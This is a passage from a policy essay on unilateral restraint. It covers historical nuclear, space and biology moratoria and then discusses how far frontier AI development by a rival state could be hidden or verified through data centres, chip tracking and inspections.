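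By the mid-1960s Sweden's armed forces had lost interest in a nuclear bomb, mainly because it would have used up the money for aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining weapons work over the next few years. Its scientists used their expertise to become leading specialists in detecting other countries' tests, and they developed one of the instruments that the CTBTO's stations use to measure radioactive xenon. In 2012 Sweden sent its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States.

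### Neither had a rival to race

South Africa and Sweden show that a government can give up a weapon it has built or could build. Their cases are much less informative about A's problem, because neither country had a rival that could have used hidden progress to defeat it after it stopped.

South Africa had feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and the tens of thousands of Cuban troops in Angola. By the time de Klerk gave his order, the Cubans were leaving under a December 1988 agreement, and the Cold War was ending. None of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear programme, secret or otherwise. The bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation, and some observers suspect the white government also did not want to leave them to its successors. South Africa kept the enriched uranium, so it retained some of its ability to build bombs again.

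Sweden had a powerful potential enemy in the Soviet Union, but a Swedish halt could not have put the Soviets ahead. They already had thousands of nuclear weapons by the 1960s and would have stayed ahead even if Sweden had built a hundred. Swedish leaders also had grounds to hope that the United States would help them in a war, although Sweden was officially neutral. A small state protected by another state's deterrent can give up its own programme, but the state providing that deterrent does not have this option.

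### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in direct-ascent tests, which use missiles fired from the ground. Four countries had destroyed their own satellites with missiles: the United States, China, India and, in November 2021, Russia. The Russian test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. Debris threatens everybody's satellites, so the situation is close to the assurance game described earlier, in which each side prefers to hold back if the others do.

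Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France made the same promise within about seven months, and the rest of the European Union followed. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. Dozens of countries joined, but those three, the only other countries that had carried out such a test, did not.

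In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the space security researcher Sarah Erickson counts 54 companies in 17 countries that have endorsed the pledge, and notes that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. She thinks repeated resolutions and regular reports could make the pledge more durable. They may, but support from companies and from countries without the weapon is a poor substitute for support from Russia and China.

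One explanation for the weak response is that the pledge was American. Cleobury writes in his RSIS commentary that no country opposes the idea in principle but that some do not want to support an American initiative. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy who also contributed to the UNIDIR annex, concludes that Washington should let other governments, preferably from the Global South, take the credit for such proposals.

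The content of the promise may matter as much. The United States had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and its promise left it free to keep that missile, improve it, and test it against an empty point in space. The promise did not cover jammers, lasers or satellites that can attack other satellites. Russia and China could fairly say that Washington was giving up the one activity it no longer needed. A rival that wanted to work secretly on anti-satellite weapons would lose almost nothing by making the same pledge, so Russia and China's refusal is a little puzzling and lends some support to Cleobury's explanation.

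No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the announcement. That could be restraint, but such tests were also rare before the announcement.

### The missile moratorium

Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles failed for a different reason. NATO thought Russia had broken it before it began. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and from 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile. By the American account, Russia fired the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and a shorter distance from a mobile one. The United States said that together these tests gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range, though no single test proved that it had one.

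The two governments argued for years about whether the missile existed. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. It kept asking for more detail, and American officials suspected that it was trying to find out how they had detected the tests. In November 2017 an American official publicly gave the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

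In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. The United States stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its container. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 1 February. The next day Russia said it would not deploy missiles of this kind in any region until American ones appeared there.

NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. If so, accepting the moratorium would have frozen a Russian advantage. In September Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries to explain the idea, and in October 2020 he offered mutual inspections and said Russia would keep the 9M729 out of its European territory. This proposal was more serious, but Russia could have driven mobile launchers back from beyond the Urals within days.

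The American case is also open to criticism. FAS accepts that the United States was technically in compliance in 2019, but faults the official US report for leaving out important context and says the government gave no evidence for some of its claims about other countries. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the forbidden range just 16 days after the treaty ended, so it had evidently been preparing while the treaty was still in force.

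The moratorium lasted until August 2025, when Russia ended it, citing American missile deployments. That December it stationed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus. Stefanovich maintains that Russia deployed no such weapons on any meaningful scale during the moratorium, which contradicts NATO's account. He acknowledges that Russia may have held back because its factories could not make enough of them. Inspectors could have settled at least some of this in 2020, but by then the alleged earlier cheating had left Russia without the trust it needed to arrange inspections. Stefanovich reports that the United States showed no interest in discussing Russia's offer until early 2022.

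### UNIDIR's conditions, tested

Bidgood and Revill draw advice for a government that acts alone from the two Cold War cases and the 1991 initiatives. They say it should act when its rival is at a similar stage of modernising its weapons, and take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. It should tell the rival privately before going public, then show that it has done what it promised. The 1991 initiatives can't confirm this advice, because it is partly based on them, but the other cases here can test it.

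| Condition | Argentina and Brazil | Anti-satellite pledge | Missile moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar stage | Roughly, as both were learning to enrich | Roughly, as all four had hit a satellite | No, if Russia had already deployed |
| Costly and hard to reverse | Partly: a secret once told stays told, but both kept their plants | No | No |
| Private notice | Yes, each time | Unclear | No, Putin's letters came seven months later |
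| Visible fulfilment | Yes, through visits and then inspectors | Yes, a test would scatter debris | No, the inspections never took place |
| Main rivals matched it | Yes | No | No |

The case that met the most conditions succeeded and the one that met the fewest failed, but three cases are mildly encouraging at best. The anti-satellite pledge is the most useful case because it suggests that similar capabilities and easy monitoring are not enough to get rivals to match a step when the state taking it gives up so little.

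Private notice looks the least important. In 1985 the Soviet Union gave Washington one day's notice of its test moratorium, and Washington took the short notice as a sign of a publicity stunt. In 1991 Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' notice, yet nobody in Moscow seems to have held it against him. Bush did telephone Gorbachev himself, but the two had also dealt with each other for years. Bidgood and Revill admit that they cannot separate the effect of how the cuts were announced from the effects of the good relationship and the size of the cuts.

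The advice about cost also needs qualifying, because Bush's and Gorbachev's cuts both saved money. They were convincing because a country that has dismantled a warhead must build another to replace it, and because the Americans went first without waiting for a response. South Africa took the step that was hardest to reverse, but it had no rival that could match it.

India and Pakistan offer some support for the point about similar stages. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared that they would stop testing. Their pauses have lasted through several crises. In her contribution to the UNIDIR study, Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani specialist in nuclear policy, says that such unilateral steps have gained time and some predictability without leading to a treaty. Neither side trusts the other, but each would know at once if the other tested again. The pauses cover only testing, and both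 countries have continued to enlarge and modernise their arsenals.

Bidgood and Revill also suggest that restraint is more viable once development has levelled off. Argentina and Brazil are a partial exception, because they opened their plants just as they were mastering the technology, though they gave up only the bomb and kept the technology. Nobody in the cases above persuaded a suspicious rival to stop work on something it was still improving and badly wanted. Bidgood and Revill expect few replies to nuclear initiatives at present, because the nuclear powers are all modernising. They expect a better opportunity once money and political support for that work stop growing, so A might have to wait until B's effort levels off by itself.

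## Moratoria by scientists, and what silence reveals

Governments usually consider restraint once a weapon exists or is close. Researchers have sometimes tried to stop earlier, when the dangerous work was still experimental and only a few laboratories could do it. No law backs such a moratorium, but if scientists ignore one, colleagues may shun them, journals may reject their papers and funders may refuse the next grant. These penalties are serious for anyone who wants a career in open science, but they hardly matter to a secret state laboratory that has its own budget and never publishes its results.

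In science, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who pauses may also lose credit to one who doesn't.

### The pact that failed in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron released two more, those could strike other atoms, and the process would grow explosively. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he saw that uranium might sustain such a reaction, and he wanted to keep any proof from Germany. He approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. His colleague I. I. Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not a remote possibility if it meant that they might die of it.

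Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what followed. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to look for the same neutrons, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had found the same, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers.

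Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to the journals, which would record the date but delay printing. That way, authors could withhold their results from the public without losing credit. Copies would go privately to laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep such a secret.

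Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes this to a letter that other Americans had published before everyone had joined the pact. Weart gives several more reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would comply, because as far as they knew the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy.

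George Pegram, the head of department, then had the Columbia papers published, partly because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard had told the physicist in confidence, but it looked like a leak.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart says this set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He calls the failure of the pact disastrous, which may be too strong, because German physicists would probably not have needed long to detect the neutrons on their own. Few laboratories could do the experiment in early 1939, but Szilard had seen the neutrons in one afternoon with a gram of rented radium.

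### A committee of physicists

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite could work, and asked the journal to delay publication. He also used the paper to put pressure on Washington. Einstein wrote a letter, which reached President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would be published unless someone delayed it.

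That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new element capable of fission, later called plutonium.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process without realizing its connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. The government took no part. When Szilard asked it for help in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

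The Berkeley paper gives some idea of how valuable the secrets were. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) say in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the paper told German scientists about the element that offered their only remotely feasible route to a bomb. The German project did nothing with the information.

### Did the missing number mislead Germany?

A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Americans used graphite, while the Germans chose heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the traditional account, Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and never saw the American figure that would have shown his mistake. Weart thought that publishing this figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles*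 (2020), the physicist Cameron Reed's survey of wartime reactor work, also treats Bothe's result as an error.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, largely clear Bothe. He had measured L, a typical distance that neutrons diffuse through graphite before being absorbed, and worked out the absorption from

absorption = 1/(3N²sL²),

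where N is the density of atoms and s measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. His value for s was about a fifth too low, so his absorption came out about a fifth too high. Fermi's value for s was almost as wrong. After correction, Bothe's graphite still absorbed 7.7 millibarns, the unit physicists use for this, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American grades. The German material contained much more boron, which swallows neutrons.

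The secret American figure was 3.0, and Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it through an experimental error. The Germans might still have learned from it that pure carbon would work and that impurities were the problem. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron within months of Bothe's test. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, since January 1940, and it was short of other coke for making steel. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

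Popp and colleagues agree that Bothe measured correctly. Reed is a co-author, so he has evidently changed his mind. Their chronology is awkward, though, because they date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the test they say led to that choice.

The newer account is convincing about the materials, but it can't show what German scientists would have tried if they had read an encouraging figure in the summer of 1940, when the army was still interested. Keeping the figure secret probably hindered Germany much less than the traditional story suggests. It may also have slowed the British, since Weart notes that their scientists regarded graphite as an unlikely choice too.

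### What Flerov noticed

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he looked through foreign journals and found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. According to the Linda Hall Library, he saw that none had been published in Britain, America or Germany for two years, and suspected that both sides in the war were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme.

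His inference was right, but it was less certain than it looks now. Suppose he began with a 20 per cent suspicion of an American bomb project, and that such a project would make the papers vanish nine times in ten. The papers might also have vanished without a bomb project, because physicists had gone to work on radar. If the chance of their vanishing without one was 15 per cent, the silence raises his suspicion to 60 per cent, but if it was 50 per cent, only to 31 per cent. Soviet physicists had themselves dropped nuclear research for other war work in 1941, so the colleagues who doubted Flerov had a reasonable case.

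The effect of his letter is also unclear. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* doubts that it would have been enough by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence reports that began arriving soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The Wilson Center credits both the scientists and the spies with prompting the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943.

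Open publication had alerted Soviet scientists too. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already cited recent papers, most of them foreign, to argue for military work on uranium. Continuing to publish would have given the Soviets technical help, but when the Americans stopped, Flerov took it as evidence that the subject was important. Secrecy can slow a rival that needs the information, but it can also alert one that was not yet trying. The Americans might have reduced the risk of alerting the Soviets by publishing more harmless papers under the same famous names.

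Flerov's reasoning also creates a problem for a party that pauses sincerely. If A's laboratories stop work on something dangerous, they will also stop publishing on it, just as they would if A had started a secret crash programme. To avoid frightening B, A could let its specialists publish on other subjects and show outsiders where they now work.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists also urged caution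 about a third kind, which involved ordinary animal DNA, but asked for no limits on other biological research.

The pause lasted about seven months. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, some 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

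Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause, and no clear breach has come to light. The pause was easy to observe because the field was small, its leaders knew each other, no company was yet selling a product, and everyone expected to resume soon. Compliance became harder as the rewards grew. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory competing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory destroyed the material, but the public did not learn of the incident for months.

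Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, but the secret Soviet weapons programme reported to the General Staff and did not depend on NIH grants. It later worked on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which was close to the first kind of experiment on Berg's list. The pause gave the programme little advantage, because in 1974 Soviet biologists were still trying to learn the basic techniques.

### Gain-of-function research

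Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new abilities. The controversial ones may make a virus deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that officials reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such experiments replaced it.

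Other governments and private funders remained free to pay for the same work. A North Carolina laboratory got permission to finish a study of a hybrid bat coronavirus that it had begun before the pause. Scientists in Wuhan also made hybrid coronaviruses, partly with American money. The NIH ruled that this work fell outside the pause because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to people, a judgement that critics have disputed ever since. Whether the pause covered a project thus depended on officials' predictions, which are hard for an outsider to check. So are researchers' intentions, which determined what Nixon's 1969 directive on biological weapons allowed.

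American policy in 2026 is based on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding at home until officials had written a new policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing it. Meanwhile, the NIH told dozens of projects to stop, including some on tuberculosis. The order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, but American grant rules still cannot stop a foreign laboratory that doesn't rely on American grants.

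### The babies of 2018

Scientists at an international summit in 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and there was broad public agreement. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He registered the trial only that month, apparently after the births.

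He had told an American Nobel laureate about the pregnancy months earlier, and several other foreign scientists knew of his plans or suspected them. Some objected in private, but none raised a public alarm, and the norm included no obvious place to report him. The work needed only a fertility clinic and a small team with widely available tools. It became public largely because He wanted the credit, and a team that did not want fame might have kept it secret for years.

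He Jiankui's heaviest punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year, 18 scientists, including Paul Berg, had called for a formal moratorium on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos.

### Why some pauses held

| Pause | Size of field | Visibility of the work | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
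| Fission papers, from 1940 | Small, with one main American journal | High until publication stopped | Enormous | American physicists complied, but Flerov noticed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small and close-knit | High among academics | Possible, but distant | Academics complied |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Small and mostly dependent on grants | High for American grant holders, patchy elsewhere | Some | Projects stopped or won exemptions, and work abroad continued |
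| Edited pregnancies, to 2018 | Large, with many capable clinics | Low | Little | One known team broke the norm in secret |

The first two pauses benefited from a small field in which most people hoped to publish, so a few editors or respected colleagues could reach nearly everyone. In the third, the funder had the same power over its own grant holders. No such group controlled the fertility clinics. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not succeed, and had no profitable uses along the way. Recombinant DNA fit that description much better in 1974 than in 1977.

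A technology's military value can either help or undermine a moratorium by scientists. Fear of Germany persuaded American physicists to accept censorship that most of them would have rejected in peacetime. But military value also brings in governments that can hire the specialists, pay them without grants and reward them without publication. Once B's government has done this, A can no longer rely on editors or funders to restrain B's scientists, though it can still count how many of them have stopped publishing.

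## How much AI development can be hidden

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States had an atomic bomb project when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. An observer would learn less from missing AI papers, because the leading companies already keep most of their methods secret. But developing a powerful AI model also takes buildings, electricity and specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than methods.

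A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers train one by running an algorithm on thousands of chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished model is a file containing those weights. Running the model to answer questions or do other work is called inference.

| Input or output | Visibility to an outsider | Main clues |
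|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | High if large, low if small | Cooling equipment, electricity use |
| Chips | Fairly high when new, lower after resale | Factory and sales records |
| Staff | Medium | Job changes, gossip, defectors |
| Training runs | Low | A busy data centre |
| Models held back from release | Low | Leaks |
| Algorithms | Very low | Publications |
| Weights | Very low | A theft that somebody notices |

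These grades are rough. Most research on the subject also assumes an agreement in which both sides declare their chips, so a side that cheats has to hide some of them. In a unilateral pause, B has declared and promised nothing. It can build data centres openly, say that they serve customers, and hide only what it does with them. A would then know roughly how much computing power B has, but not whether B is using it to train a dangerous model.

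### Buildings and power

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends watching computing power because large amounts of it are detectable, governments can restrict who gets it, and inspectors can measure it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share.

Larger sites are easier to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and must remove as much heat. That usually takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

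In one test, software that searched satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A nearly constant power draw, day and night, distinguishes a data centre from most offices, but not from cold stores or cryptocurrency mines. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. A team that inspected ten sites a week would need about two and a half years to visit 1,325 sites and nearly 60 years to visit 30,000.

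All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Whether a site of that size matters depends on what A is worried about. Many proposals cap the total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. If N chips each perform r useful operations a second, a training run of C operations takes C/(Nr) seconds. The table uses an assumed r of 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

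| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10 months | About 800 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | About 10 months |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include strict limits at both ends of this range. Satellites could help a lot in policing a limit of 10²⁷, but very little in policing one of 10²⁴.

### Chips that go missing

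In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several sites can work together as one. New chips are fairly easy to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

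Chips that customers already own are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, which would be hard to hide.

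Smuggling gives some idea of how much a registry might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Buyers may have put these chips in commercial data centres rather than secret projects, but a registry based on American sales records would still have badly undercounted China's computing power.

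### Work that leaves few traces

From outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. The two kinds of work may use power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would be a reliable test against a state trying to disguise its training.

Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. A better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer chips, and it may begin as an idea that a few people test in an ordinary office. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 for much less than American frontier models cost, and credited the savings partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. They found out when DeepSeek published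 the model, which a company working in secret would not have done.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If B stole the weights of A's latest model, B could speed up its own training even while A's was paused. A would still have the original file, so it may not notice the theft.

A company can also use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model might do AI research during that time, so B's public products could make B look further behind than it is. Even a developer's own government may know little about this internal use. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list for American policymakers, includes measures to give the government and the public a better view of AI research done by AI systems.

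Insiders are a better source of evidence than satellites. A defector did more to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a secret AI project would also need engineers who know what they are building. Small sites employ fewer people who might talk, but a project that spread its chips over a great many of them would probably need many accomplices, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

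### How the checks would work

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

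Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, would let AI keep improving under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of its contributors, describes similar first steps. The governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips through customer records and the power use of large data centres, and move them all to licensed sites that each side's auditors can enter.

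At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, install cameras to check that none leave, and look for hidden rooms. They would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that the site's operators log all its work and show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden training run.

To test the log, inspectors choose some entries at random, run the same calculations again and compare the results. If a fraction f of the entries are false and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

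1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the entries in a site's log are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.01 per cent are false, the chance falls to 3 per cent, but a large training run uses so much chip time that it would be hard to hide in that small a share of the log. The checks reveal nothing about chips that the site never declared.

Rerunning a company's work also means handling its code and data, so the transparency–security trade-off applies to AI too. An article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, suggests using cryptography to prove that the right program ran on the right data without showing the data to the other side. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which equipment on the data centre's network records the traffic, and computers with no outside connection rerun random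 samples. The design does not require a chip that both sides trust.

A simpler check limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together usually have to exchange huge updates, while a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart think such a limit could badly hamper training while still allowing inference, with only minor changes to existing technology.

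The chips could do some of the checking. A chip could show roughly where it is by replying quickly to servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart, who also discuss the built-in monitors that Aarne and Petrie studied, estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

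Finally, inspectors can interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. Of the checks described here, only interviews and whistleblowing could cover research ideas as well as chips. The draft treaty would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and would rely on such methods to enforce the restrictions.

| Check | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Following chips | Company records exist, but no shared international registry |
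| Counting chips, cameras | Possible now, if the host government allows access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, but staff need protection |
| Limiting data flow between chips | Needs minor changes and physical access |
| Rerunning samples of work | Small pilots |
| Location checks and monitors in chips | Need development and better protection against tampering |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of the pilots. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a system to rerun work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test bed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but its claim is modest because it covers only a single rack.

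AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a big run at a declared site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. The cost looks manageable. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which the people who wrote Plan A estimated that the first hardware would cost under $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

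Nearly all of this would require B to let in A's people or equipment. Pausing alone gives A no right to enter B's sites, though A can open its own.

### Estimates of a secret project

Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, and 1.5 per cent of those would be about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million, or 5 per cent, may be unaccounted for, so Plan A assumes that governments can track chips considerably better than outside researchers can. This is reasonable, since governments can demand records. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5 per cent of those would leave a secret project with about 30,000, a size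 that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even at a single site.

The estimate of a decade is much less certain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of secret projects a best guess and says that many of the project's team had different intuitions. The estimate also depends on the rest of the plan working, so that new chips stop reaching the secret project while legal projects with far more computing power keep improving. In a unilateral pause, B could keep all its chips and buy more. A would also have stopped making progress, so even a slow project would eventually overtake it.

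These estimates are more about how large a secret project could be than how soon anyone would find it. Secret nuclear programmes typically stayed hidden for two to nine years. If Plan A's estimate is right, a similar delay in detecting a small AI project would still leave time to respond. But it would be far too long if B could make a decisive advance in months.

Detection will also get harder as algorithms and chips improve, because developers will need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. If the number fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four, by which time the site would look like a supermarket. The contributor's essay on Plan A concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible.

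Developers can also spread training over several sites, a method called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor quite small data centres. So far, the largest successful distributed run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, which nobody could organise in secret.

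Plan A tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, but critics dispute its approach. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted penalties for sharing new methods and proposed placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then know about any very efficient method, and either could use it secretly on a few hidden chips. Publishing research makes it easier to check what one country is doing, but it also gives the results to a rival's hidden project.

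### Sabotage in place of trust

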